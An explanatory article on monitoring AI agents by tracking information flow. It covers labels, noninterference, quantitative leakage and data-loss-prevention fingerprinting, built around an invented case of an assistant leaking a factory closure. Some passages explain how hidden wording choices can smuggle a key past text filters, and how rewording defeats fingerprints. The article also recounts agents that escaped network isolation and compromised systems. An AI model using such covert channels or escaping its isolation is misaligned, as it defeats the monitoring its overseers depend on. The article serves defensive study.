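# Monitoring AI outputs by where information flows

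## How a harmless-looking output can disclose a secret

Information-flow monitoring supervises a computer system by tracking where its data came from and where it is going. For an AI system, this means judging an email, a web request or a payment by the data that went into it and by who will receive it. The more familiar approach, content inspection, judges an output by its text alone. A person or a program reads the message and looks for anything that shouldn't be there. Computer scientists developed flow tracking for ordinary programs long before language models existed. It matters for AI because the same system may now read private files and write to outsiders within a minute, and because a message can reveal a secret without quoting any of it.

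### How an agent works

The systems discussed here are agents, meaning language models that work in a loop, reading data and acting through tools such as email, files or web requests. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop. Ordinary software around the model keeps a conversation history, which starts with the developer's instructions and the user's task. The software sends the model the whole history and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request to run an outside function with arguments the model generates. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software controls whether the call is carried out. If it is, the software adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

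A monitor can act between an agent's request to use a tool and the tool's execution. Some tools only fetch things, such as a file or a search result, while others change the world outside, by sending an email or running a command. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call these retrieval tools and execution tools. Flow monitoring makes a similar distinction between sources and sinks. A source is a place where labelled data enters the system, and the label records who may read the data or how far to trust its origin. A sink is a place where data leaves or takes effect. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) study attacks, so in *Ghost in the Agent* they define a source more narrowly, as a tool whose results may contain text an attacker controls. When the goal is to keep secrets, a private file is also a source. The same tool can be both a source and a sink,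 as when a web search sends out a query and brings back text.

After a few turns, the conversation history may contain the user's request, two private documents, a stranger's email and part of a web page. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) points out that this puts information from different owners, some more trustworthy than others, into one context. The model processes all of it as a single stream of text. An engineer can trace a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but can't trace information that way inside a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google and several universities and companies, argues that the only safe assumption at present is that every input may have influenced the output.

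### The Leeds memo

Suppose an operations manager at a manufacturer with plants in Leeds, Derby and Hull asks her AI assistant to answer her outstanding supplier emails. One is from a firm that maintains the machinery at all three plants and wants to know which sites to quote for next year. The assistant searches the manager's files for next year's site plans and finds a confidential memo about the board's decision to close Leeds in December. Only the manager and four directors may read the memo until the company has told its staff. The assistant then calls its email tool to send this reply: "Thank you for getting in touch. Please quote for Derby and Hull. We won't need a quote for Leeds next year."

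The reply is polite, accurate and responsive, but it discloses the closure. A contractor who has worked at the plant for eleven years would see few innocent explanations for the reply, and could rule out the main one, that a rival has won the work, with a couple of phone calls. If the manager had written the reply herself, she would probably have asked for all three quotes or put off answering.

A text filter has only those three sentences to work from. They contain no phrase from the memo, no figure, no "confidential", and no mention of a closure or of jobs. A cleverer filter would not obviously help, because the same sentences would be harmless at a company that had openly signed a maintenance deal with someone else for Leeds. No rule about wording can get both cases right. A reviewer who had the memo open alongside the email might well spot the problem, but that reviewer would already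 know which secret to look for, and content inspection has to work without that knowledge.

A flow check starts with what the assistant read before writing the email. It had read the memo, which only the manager and four directors may read, and the supplier's message, which only the manager and the supplier may read. Only the manager is on both lists, so the software blocks the email to the supplier or asks the manager first. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar case in which a user, Alex, asks an agent to answer his mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them. Only Alex may see what the agent writes after reading both messages, so the agent may not send it to Marco unprompted.

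This check is based on what the assistant read before writing the email, not on what the email means. It can therefore catch a leak that a text filter might miss, but it would also have stopped "Thanks, I'll come back to you next week" if the assistant had written that after opening the memo. The check also requires a complete record of what the assistant read. If the assistant had learned of the closure from an unlabelled note from last month, the email would have gone out.

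### What readers of the text miss

Several experiments bear on how common leaks like the one in the invented case are, and on whether a good reader usually catches them. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compared the simplest kind of content inspection, which looks for exact copies of the secret, with a judgement of meaning. Exact matching found the secret in 88 samples where the output contained all of it. In another 12, the output revealed part of the secret's meaning without any exact match.

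In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but a second model, shown two stories and asked which one went with a given word, chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model whose secret was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Holtzman and West also describe a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is short of capital, whose report on an unrelated topic repeatedly uses phrases about running out of money. The effect depends heavily on how much freedom the writer has. Short jokes leaked nothing, and only one of the five main models leaked through five-paragraph essays. A two-line business email is closer to the joke than to the story in this respect,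 which suggests that leaks like the Leeds one come mostly from the substance of a useful answer and less from mood or imagery.

Many privacy tests rely on model-based judges, which also perform poorly. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an observer could infer facts about a user, such as a health condition, from routine outputs of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. A judge that only read the text recognised 8.2% of the true facts and wrongly asserted 2.4% of the false ones. A classifier trained on that model's outputs recognised 14.0% of the true facts at the same error rate, and 63.8% at a much higher one. The routine outputs therefore carried the information, but extracting it took a classifier built for one model, and even that classifier was far from reliable.

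An output does not have to be text, either. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, giving them background about the user that the purchase did not require. An agent buying glucose test strips might reveal that its user was recently divorced by clicking a filter or browsing a section that implies it, without ever typing it. The agents disclosed information through clicks, scrolling and navigation five times as often as through typed text. The exact ratio deserves some caution because the agents ran on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and another model scored the implied disclosures. In the Leeds example, the supplier might send a web form with a tick-box for each site, and the assistant could disclose the secret by leaving one box empty.

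### A mistake, a trick, or a purpose of the model's own

In the Leeds case so far, nobody meant any harm. The assistant revealed the secret by mistake, because it answered the question without considering what the answer would disclose. Such mistakes happen at scale. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reported that agents had put more than 13,000 images into public repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A fairly modest defence can help a good deal against mistakes, because the agent is not trying to get round it. The software can check whether the recipient is on the list of permitted readers and ask a person if not. Keeping irrelevant data away from the agent also helps. When Roh and colleagues removed the unneeded background before the agent started, task success rose by up to 17.9%, whereas telling the agent to be discreet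 did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

Now suppose the supplier's email contains a paragraph asking any AI assistant that reads it for the planned status of every site. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in data the model reads to make it act for an outsider. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), filters that try to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie. One of ChatGPT's defences therefore looks for information learned in the conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks the transmission. To handle injection,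 a flow monitor has to track whether the source of information is trusted as well as whether the information is secret, so that text from a stranger cannot trigger a consequential action.

Models have become much harder to fool with hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that such attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in one general test and zero across 129 browser scenarios. But an outsider does not always need hidden instructions. A supplier could, for example, send a half-completed site schedule and ask the agent to help finish it. Shim and colleagues got agents to disclose private records through ordinary-looking requests, such as an invitation to contribute to a shared document. The agent did not treat this as a request for information, so it never ran its privacy checks. The new approaches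 obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items, against a defence that had held earlier attacks to at most 3.0%.

The last possibility is that the model moves data for its own ends. In that case, it might have deliberately worded the Leeds email to pass review. Tracking untrusted text does not help here, because nobody needs to have tampered with the inbox. The model may also learn what the monitor checks and look for a way out that it does not cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a real incident that comes close. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service meant for fetching software packages to send messages between runs that should have been isolated. They got past network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside attacker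 directed them, but they were still pursuing their assigned tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of any hidden aim. A defence against a model with its own ends has to sit outside the model, cover every exit and withstand deliberate probing.

Most published results concern model mistakes and attacks by outsiders. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on agent security and found that earlier research had concentrated on particular attacks, mainly prompt injection. Their "internal adversary" category covers people who corrupt a model or its memory, not a model with its own aims. Costa and colleagues trust the model but accept that it makes mistakes. Shim and colleagues assume an agent that would never leak on purpose, and Cai and colleagues consider an attacker who can only publish or send content. Even *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for treating every model as untrusted,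 draws its eleven case studies from outside attacks. A detection rate measured under these assumptions is a poor guide to how well the same monitor would catch a model that was trying to evade it.

### Evasion and how to measure it

Here, an output evades a monitor when it gets protected information to someone who should not have it and the monitor neither blocks nor flags the transfer. This can happen without intent. The well-meant Leeds email evades a text filter as completely as a deliberate leak would.

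The most obvious measure of a monitor is its rate of missed flows, the share of real forbidden transfers that it lets through. Cai and colleagues report that their auditing tool, NeuroTaint, found 93.5% of the real flows in a benchmark of 400 scenarios, so it missed 6.5%. Researchers count false alarms in two ways. Some give the share of alarms that are wrong, which for NeuroTaint was about 8%. Others give the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, such as the 2.4% for the text judge that Fairoze and colleagues tested. The second figure can make a monitor look better than it is when leaks are rare. Suppose 10 messages in every 1,000 leak something, and a monitor performs exactly as well as that judge. It would catch about one leak and hold up about 24 harmless messages.

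Monitors also block some useful work. One that blocked everything would miss nothing, so a leak rate means little without a figure for the tasks the agent could still complete. Shim and colleagues report both for their defence, FlowSeal. Between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent kept 72.4% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best rival defence. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. *Sightline* (2026), a method for working out which inputs actually reached a tool call, removed half of the needless labels that a cautious tracker attaches, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated many arrangements of agents under cautious labelling and found that better design reduces the loss of useful work but cannot eliminate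 it. Percentages from different papers are rarely comparable, because one counts leaked items, another whole episodes and a third individual flows.

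## What it means for information to flow

In the Leeds example, the software compared two lists of readers and found only the manager on both. Computer scientists developed the theory behind that comparison in the 1970s and 1980s, for programs in which every variable has a name and every decision is a line of code. Costa and colleagues applied its main definitions to AI agents with few changes. But the theory has more than one definition of a secure system, and an agent can meet one of them while still letting an outsider work out what the board has decided.

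### Labels and how they combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the standard account of labels. It describes a computer system as a set of objects that hold information, each with a label. A rule written A → B means that information labelled A may move into an object labelled B. Another rule gives the label of anything a program computes from several inputs. In Denning's account, information flows from one object to another whenever information in the first affects the value of the second. Copying is the most obvious case, but not the only one. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the rules forbid.

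The labels can be levels, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. For an office assistant, a more useful label is the set of people who may read the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of two documents, x and y. If A, B and C may read x, and B, C and D may read y, then only B and C may read a text made from both:

$$R_x \sqcup R_y = R_x \cap R_y = \{B,C\}$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the two sets of readers, and the symbol ⊔ stands for the join, the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both originals. If the combined text also went to A, A could learn something about y. Keeping the combined text from C would protect nothing, since C may read both documents.

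Labels that combine in this way form a lattice. Some pairs in a lattice have no order (a document for A and B is neither more nor less secret than one for C and D), but every pair has a join. Denning argues that any consistent set of flow rules will have this structure. For example, a rule that allows c := a + b but forbids c := a makes no sense, because a program could set b to zero and get the same result. If information may move from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to move from A to C, because a program could already send it there through B. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is, so software can check an agent's tool calls one at a time.

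Integrity labels combine in the opposite direction. An integrity label is the set of everyone who may have written the data, and the join of two labels is their union, because anyone who could have tampered with either input could have influenced the result. When the assistant drafts an email from the board memo and the supplier's message, both the memo's author and the supplier may have shaped the draft.

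### Explicit flow, implicit flow and covert channels

Suppose a program holds the Leeds memo and a yes-or-no variable called `closing`, and the supplier can read two other variables, `reply` and `sites`.

```
reply := memo
if closing then sites := 2 else sites := 3
if closing then search_archive()
```

The first line causes an explicit flow, because it copies the memo into a place the supplier can read. The second causes an implicit flow. The numbers 2 and 3 are constants that don't come from the memo, but a supplier who sees a 2 knows that a plant is closing, because the program used the secret to choose which constant to write. The third line changes nothing that the supplier can read, but its archive search delays the reply by some minutes if Leeds is closing. A supplier who knew this could learn the secret from when the reply arrives. This is a covert channel, which *A Note on the Confinement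 Problem* (Lampson, 1973) defined as one "not intended for information transfer at all". A flow can be both implicit and covert, because "implicit" describes how the secret got out, through a decision, and "covert" describes the medium.

The assistant could leak the closure in any of these ways. If it writes that Leeds will shut in December, the flow is explicit. If it chooses between two stock replies, one asking for two quotes and the other for three, the flow is implicit. If the memo prompts it to look up contract terms on the supplier's website eleven times instead of once, the number of visits is a covert channel. The email in the original example, with its "We won't need a quote for Leeds next year", is harder to classify, because a language model generates every word and no line of code shows whether it transformed the memo or only acted on it. Costa and colleagues take a cautious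 approach. Their software labels whatever the model writes with the join of the labels on everything the model was shown, so a paraphrase carries the same label as a copy.

The assistant can also disclose the closure by not replying. Denning's example is the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts with a nonzero value. An observer who finds b unchanged knows that a was not zero, even though the program never carried out the assignment. Similarly, suppose the assistant normally answers requests for quotes the same morning, but holds back when it finds the closure memo because the matter looks delicate. The silence gives a supplier who always hears by lunchtime some information, though only a little, because emails go unanswered for many reasons. It also leaves no text for a filter to read or tool call for a flow monitor to check.

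A monitor can itself leak information when it blocks an output. If it blocks the assistant's email reply only when the assistant has opened a closure memo, a missing reply suggests that such a memo exists. Denning noticed the same problem in ordinary computer systems. A program could break the rules a number of times that depended on a secret, and the program's owner could then work out the secret from the record of aborted operations.

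Labels that software updates while a program runs can miss implicit flows altogether. Denning reproduces a program by Fenton, a Cambridge researcher, in which a is secret and b and c start with public labels:

```
b := c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | b and c are false and public | b and c are false and public |
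| Line 2 | skipped, so c stays false and public | c becomes true and secret |
| Line 3 | b becomes true and stays public | skipped, so b stays false and public |

Either way, b ends up equal to the secret with a public label. The software raises a label only when an assignment happens, but here the information flows through an assignment that was skipped. Denning's remedy was to have a compiler read the program beforehand, find every variable that a skipped branch could have changed, and add instructions to raise those labels too. This works because the skipped branch is in the code, whereas there is no list of what else an agent might have done when it decides against a tool call.

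Covert channels are harder still. Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak data through the bill, which it can vary and the owner has to see. Lampson thought that a restricted format could cut the information in a bill to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that getting to zero would take far more drastic measures. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel, meaning one that exists to carry information but can carry more than it should. The Leeds email is also a legitimate channel. His example of a covert channel was a program that varies how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can detect the change in speed. Forbidding the program to call any other would confine it, but he thought this quite impractical. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously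 identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Denning left covert channels out of her model, and Costa and colleagues leave out timing and the length of network packets.

### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) stated what an outsider must not be able to notice, rather than tracing where information might go. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

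They made this exact by imagining a machine that takes a sequence of commands, w, from its various users. Write $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ for what user u sees after the whole sequence, and $w_{-G}$ for the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with a second group if, for every sequence w and every user u in that second group,

$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(w_{-G})$$

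If G is the board and u is the supplier, deleting the board's decision and the memo from the company's history must leave the supplier with exactly the same email. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) gives an often more convenient version that changes the secret instead of deleting it. All runs whose inputs differ only in the secret must look the same to the observer.

Both versions compare runs, so inspecting a single output cannot establish noninterference. Suppose no plant is closing after all, and the company could use either of two assistants to request a quote. The first takes the list of sites from the company's public website. The second reads the board papers and leaves out any plant that is due to close. Either one would send the supplier the same email: "Please quote for all three sites." The first assistant's email discloses nothing about the board's plans, but a supplier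 who knows how the second assistant works could infer from its email that Leeds is safe for another year. Nobody could tell the assistants apart by reading the email, because they differ only in what they would have sent if the board had decided otherwise.

Even a complete log of a run cannot show whether a system satisfies noninterference, because that depends on which other runs were possible. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes rules that can be checked on each run by itself from rules about the whole set of runs a system could produce. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a rule of the first type, and a monitor can enforce it by watching a single run. Noninterference is of the second type, which the paper calls a hyperproperty. A monitor that sees only one run can guarantee noninterference only by enforcing a stricter rule,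 such as the one about files and networks, which also blocks a good deal of harmless behavior.

For ordinary programs, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* by Denning and Denning describes another method, a check that can prove before a program runs that its public results cannot depend on confidential input. The check is simple enough to build into most compilers, and it covers every branch, including those that a particular run would skip. The same kind of analysis would not help with a language model, because it would show only that every input may have influenced the output.

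Language models also make random choices, so two runs may differ even when the secret is the same. For a model that samples its words, the comparison therefore has to be between the probabilities of outputs. Requiring only that the same outputs remain possible whatever the secret is would be too weak, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing specifies how it chooses among them. Both outputs are possible for either value of the secret, yet a system that always outputs the secret fits the description. Even a system that picks each option a third of the time outputs the correct value two times in three. Costa and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their proofs by assuming that the model is deterministic.

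Noninterference is strict, but it covers only what the person applying it counts as visible. Goguen and Meseguer assume that everything a user learns from the system appears in the modelled output, so a model without a clock cannot represent timing leaks. They also set aside the aggregation problem, in which someone infers a secret from facts they are allowed to know. The supplier might see from job ads that Leeds has stopped hiring and from a planning notice that the site is for sale. Neither fact is secret, and in Denning's lattice the join of two public labels is also public.

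### Explicit secrecy

Taint trackers don't enforce noninterference. Languages such as Perl and Ruby had them built in, and researchers had made them for phone apps, long before anyone gave a general account of what they guarantee. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) gave one by extending a definition by Volpano that worked only for simple programs.

The idea is to take one run of the program and write down only the steps that moved or changed data, leaving out the decisions that led to them. This gives a fixed recipe, g. If replaying the recipe with different secrets always shows the outsider the same thing, the run contains no forbidden explicit flow. In the form that Costa and colleagues use, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two possible states of the data the agent's tools can reach, and $=_L$ means that two states agree on everything public. Every recipe g that a run from $d_1$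 can produce must satisfy

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

Under noninterference, the agent would start again from $d_2$ and might decide differently, whereas explicit secrecy holds the decisions fixed. In the three-line program above, `reply := memo` fails the test because replaying it with a different memo gives a different reply. The second line passes because, if Leeds is closing, the recipe is `sites := 2`, which gives 2 whatever the memo contains.

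Explicit secrecy, usually thought of as the weaker property, permits leaks that noninterference forbids, but Schoepe and colleagues point out that it also forbids some programs that leak nothing. One of their examples outputs a secret number if the number is zero, and otherwise outputs a zero written into the program. The outsider sees zero every time, so the program satisfies noninterference. But when the secret is zero, the recipe is "output the secret", which violates explicit secrecy. An assistant would do much the same if it copied a plant's status from a confidential file when the status was "open", and typed "open" itself otherwise. The outsider would learn nothing, but a taint tracker would still flag the copied status.

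The case against holding agents to noninterference is that they could then do very little. An agent picks each action after reading the results of earlier ones. Once it has read something secret, its choice of what to do next, or whether to act at all, might depend on the secret. Nobody can examine the choices it would have made with a different secret, so a cautious monitor has to treat its choices as dependent on the secret. Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean banning every action an outsider might see after any action that might read confidential data. For example, an assistant that had looked at the manager's calendar could no longer accept a meeting. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. A login page violates noninterference whenever it rejects a wrong password, because the rejection rules out one possibility.

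Costa and colleagues therefore settle for explicit secrecy, which their system FIDES enforces, and they accept that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise when the agent is merely careless, since it then has no reason to put secrets into the order of its actions. It is a much worse one when someone chooses the decisions in order to leak secrets. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe with malicious code, where the attacker decides which flows to exploit. The leaks also add up, because a hundred visible yes-or-no decisions can reveal up to a hundred yes-or-no facts. Even a leak that is limited in amount can reveal something important, since the Leeds closure is a single yes-or-no fact.

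### Flow as a quantity in bits

If some leakage is unavoidable, it helps to know how much there is. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, describes quantitative theories as a way to relax noninterference and tolerate the small leaks that are necessary in practice. The usual measure is entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If a secret S has possible values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, an outsider's uncertainty about it is

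$$H(S) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among sixteen equally likely values has 4. What an observation Y reveals about the secret is the mutual information,

$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - H(S \mid Y)$$

where the last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the outsider has seen Y. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) put it as a slogan: "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty".

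Suppose the supplier knows that the manufacturer will close at most one plant, and thinks it equally likely to be Leeds, Derby, Hull or none. The supplier then has 2 bits of uncertainty. If the assistant's reply always lists exactly the plants that will stay open, it reveals all 2 bits. If the reply shows only whether Leeds is closing, it reveals about 0.81 bits on average. A quarter of the time the supplier learns everything, and the rest of the time three possibilities remain, so the average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits. If a secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the version of Clarkson and Schneider's random system that chooses each option a third of the time leaks about 0.08 bits.

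These figures are averages, which can mislead. For example, two systems might handle a random 128-bit encryption key. One always reveals the key's first bit. The other prints the entire key if its first seven bits are all zero, and otherwise prints a fixed message. The same formula gives a leak of 1 bit for the first system and 1.01 bits for the second, even though the second reveals the whole key one time in 128 and almost nothing the rest of the time. Smith insists that a theory of this kind must give appropriate security guarantees, and the average alone does not give one here. Anyone relying on the average would also want to know the outsider's chance of guessing the key outright, which is about 1 in 128 for the second system and vanishingly small for the first.

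### How much an acceptable message can carry

Counting bits also shows a limit on content inspection that no improvement in reading can remove. Suppose there are N ways to word a message, all equally acceptable to the filter. The sender can pick any of them, and the choice itself can tell the recipient which of N things is true. The message can therefore carry up to

$$\log_2 N$$

bits on top of what it openly states. If a sentence has 16 acceptable wordings, the choice among them can carry 4 bits. A message of 32 such sentences has $16^{32} = 2^{128}$ acceptable versions, enough to carry a 128-bit encryption key. Each version would mean the same to an ordinary reader, and none would contain any recognisable piece of the key.

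A cleverer filter helps only if it accepts fewer versions of a message. To limit the hidden content to b bits, it must accept no more than $2^b$ versions. To allow zero bits, it must accept exactly one version, so the filter's designer has in effect written the message. Even then, the sender can convey one bit by choosing whether to send the message, if the recipient is waiting for it.

The calculation gives an upper limit under strong assumptions. The sender must be free to choose any wording, independently in each sentence, and the recipient must know the code that links wordings to meanings. The text must also arrive unaltered, because a person or program that rewrote it on the way would destroy much of the hidden content. The supplier in the Leeds example has no code, and an assistant that leaks by mistake isn't using one, so the limit matters mainly when sender and recipient are cooperating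 against the monitor.

The wordings also probably won't be equally natural. If an inspector can compare many messages, a sender that wants to escape notice has to use each wording about as often as an ordinary writer would, and the capacity falls from $\log_2 N$ to the entropy of that ordinary usage. Watching for unusual style therefore slows the sender but does not stop it. Suppose one of the 16 wordings normally appears half the time and the other 15 share the rest equally. Each sentence can then carry about 2.95 bits instead of 4, and the same key needs 44 sentences instead of 32.

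Leaks without a code are much smaller. Even the highest success rate in Holtzman and West's storytelling experiment, 79%, amounts to about a quarter of a bit per choice, if the errors were split evenly between the two options.

Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a cheaper alternative to closing it, for customers willing to accept some leakage. Costa and colleagues apply a similar idea to answers that an isolated model extracts from untrusted or confidential text. They rank the permitted types of answer by how much information each can carry, from a yes or no, which holds at most 1 bit, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text, which has no fixed limit. The protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. If 10 bits of a random 128-bit key leak, an attacker still has $2^{118}$ possibilities to try, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether Leeds is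 closing.

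## Data loss prevention: recognising sensitive data as it leaves

Companies were trying to keep secrets out of email long before they had AI assistants. Their usual tool is data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation and warns the sender, logs the event or blocks the message. It runs on mail servers, staff laptops and file-sharing services, and some companies now also run it on whatever their staff send to outside AI models. DLP mostly deals with mistakes, such as someone attaching the wrong spreadsheet. The sender and recipient rarely share a code, so the counting argument against text filters is less of a problem for DLP than one might expect. Rewording is a much bigger problem, because language models reword almost everything they handle.

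*Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, 2013) sorts DLP methods by what they examine. Content-based methods analyse the text. Content tagging attaches a tag to a confidential file and applies rules to the tag. Context-based methods use the circumstances of a transfer, such as its source, destination, file type and time. Patterns, exact matching, fingerprints and trained classifiers all work on text. File labels record something about origin, and destination rules depend on who will receive the data, so DLP has included a simple kind of flow monitoring for years. Planted markers combine the two approaches, because the software searches the text for them and a match shows which file the text came from.

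### Patterns and exact records

The simplest content check looks for text in a certain format. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule that looks for 14 to 19 digits and then applies the Luhn test, which card issuers design their numbers to pass. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. A made-up short number, 5017, passes because 7 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 10, while 5018 fails. Only about one random string of digits in ten passes, so the test rules out most order numbers and tracking codes of the right length. A company can add a similar check to its own patterns. Microsoft's *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check* gives the example of an eight-digit licence number whose last digit is a checksum.

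Detectors differ a lot in how much sensitive data they find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of document images, compared four detectors with human annotations on 1,773 documents. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number. Google's DLP service found 93%, Amazon's found 77%, and Microsoft's Azure service found 70%. The annotators recorded eleven types of sensitive information, seven of which no detector supported. *LeakageBench* (2026), another test on document images, reports that Google's service covers a quarter of the benchmark's identifier types.

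Pattern filters work less well when personal details appear in ordinary sentences. In *SafeGPT* (2026), which used synthetic prompts, a pattern filter caught 66.7% of the prompts that disclosed personal data and a keyword filter caught 40%. Neither raised a false alarm on that set. On a second set, covering healthcare, finance and company secrets, about half of the pattern filter's alarms were false.

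Exact matching cuts false alarms by looking for particular people's data instead of anything in the right format. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes the steps. The company exports a table of records, such as one row per customer with a Social Security number, name and date of birth. Its software turns each value into a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the text but impractical to reverse. The software mixes in an extra value, called a salt, which makes it harder to recover the numbers by hashing every possible one. Only the hashes go to the DLP service.

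When a message goes out, the service uses an ordinary pattern to find anything that looks like a Social Security number, hashes it and checks whether the hash is in the table. If it is, the service looks nearby for other values from the same row, such as the surname, and each one it finds raises the confidence of the match. The table can hold 100 million rows, and the company can refresh it daily. The method needs a main field that a pattern can find, so it suits records about customers, patients and employees, but not information such as a decision to close a factory, which has no such field.

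### Document fingerprints

Fingerprinting protects documents such as the board memo, whose secrets are in sentences. Shapira and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The software splits the confidential document into words, takes every overlapping sequence of a few words, hashes each sequence and stores the hashes. It then hashes each outgoing text the same way and counts the matches. If the count exceeds a threshold, it treats the outgoing text as a copy.

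Suppose the Leeds memo contains the sentence "The board will close the Leeds plant in early December." Its ten words form eight three-word sequences: "the board will", "board will close", "will close the", "close the Leeds", "the Leeds plant", "Leeds plant in", "plant in early" and "in early December". If someone changes "close" to "shut", the three sequences containing "close" disappear and five remain. Changing every third word removes all eight, even though seven of the ten words remain. "Production at the Yorkshire site stops before Christmas" also shares no sequence with the original, though any employee would understand it the same way.

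Products let the administrator choose how much has to match. Cisco offers settings of 20%, 60% and 80%. If a product measured the match over the example sentence alone, the version with "shut" would score 62.5%, which is enough at 60% but not at 80%. Microsoft allows settings from 30% to 90% and warns that a high setting misses more copies, while a low one raises more false alarms. Microsoft's fingerprints work best on standard forms, such as a blank patent application, because people filling in the form leave its printed wording in place. They do not work on password-protected files or files that contain only images.

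Products also need a minimum amount of text to find a match. Microsoft requires at least 256 characters in the template, and Symantec's *Data Loss Prevention IDM policy not doing partial matches* gives a minimum of 300 for a partial match. Broadcom, Symantec's owner, counts a file as an exact match only if it has the same format, length and whole-file hash as the original, so adding one comma prevents a match. Standard wording causes false matches. A fingerprint of an entire email includes the sender's signature block, so a naive system would flag unrelated emails from that person, such as an invitation to a poker game.

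Shapira and colleagues proposed a looser fingerprint. It allows gaps in a sequence, so that "board will the" counts as well as "board will close", and it sorts the words alphabetically so their order does not matter. It also discards sequences that appear in harmless documents, such as those in the signature block. The researchers tested it on book passages that paid workers had reworded by hand, and measured how often a reworded confidential passage scored higher than a reworded harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary fingerprints reached 77.6% with four-word sequences, 84.7% with three and 92.3% with two, while the looser ones reached 98.6%. The looser fingerprints also needed about 46 times as many stored records and ran at an eighth of the speed. The researchers tried around 3,000 combinations of settings and published the most interesting, so all of these figures probably overstate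 performance a little.

### How well detection survives rewording

Independent tests of commercial DLP products on reworded text are hard to find. The closest substitute is research on plagiarism detection, which uses much the same techniques on longer texts.

Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, describe a contest in which language models had reworded paragraphs from one scientific paper for use in another. Competing programs received both papers and had to find the borrowed paragraphs. A program from 2012 that matches word sequences recovered 8% of the borrowed text, or 5% when all passages count equally regardless of length. On an older collection of plagiarised documents, the same program had recovered 35% and 24% by the same two measures. Most of the instructions given to the language models asked only for a paraphrase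 suited to a professional audience, not for one that would be hard to detect.

The best method compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It found 82% of the borrowed text, but only 58% of what it flagged was borrowed. The share of false alarms would be much larger in a mail system, because leaks are far rarer in mail than plagiarism was in the contest, where three-quarters of the paired papers contained it.

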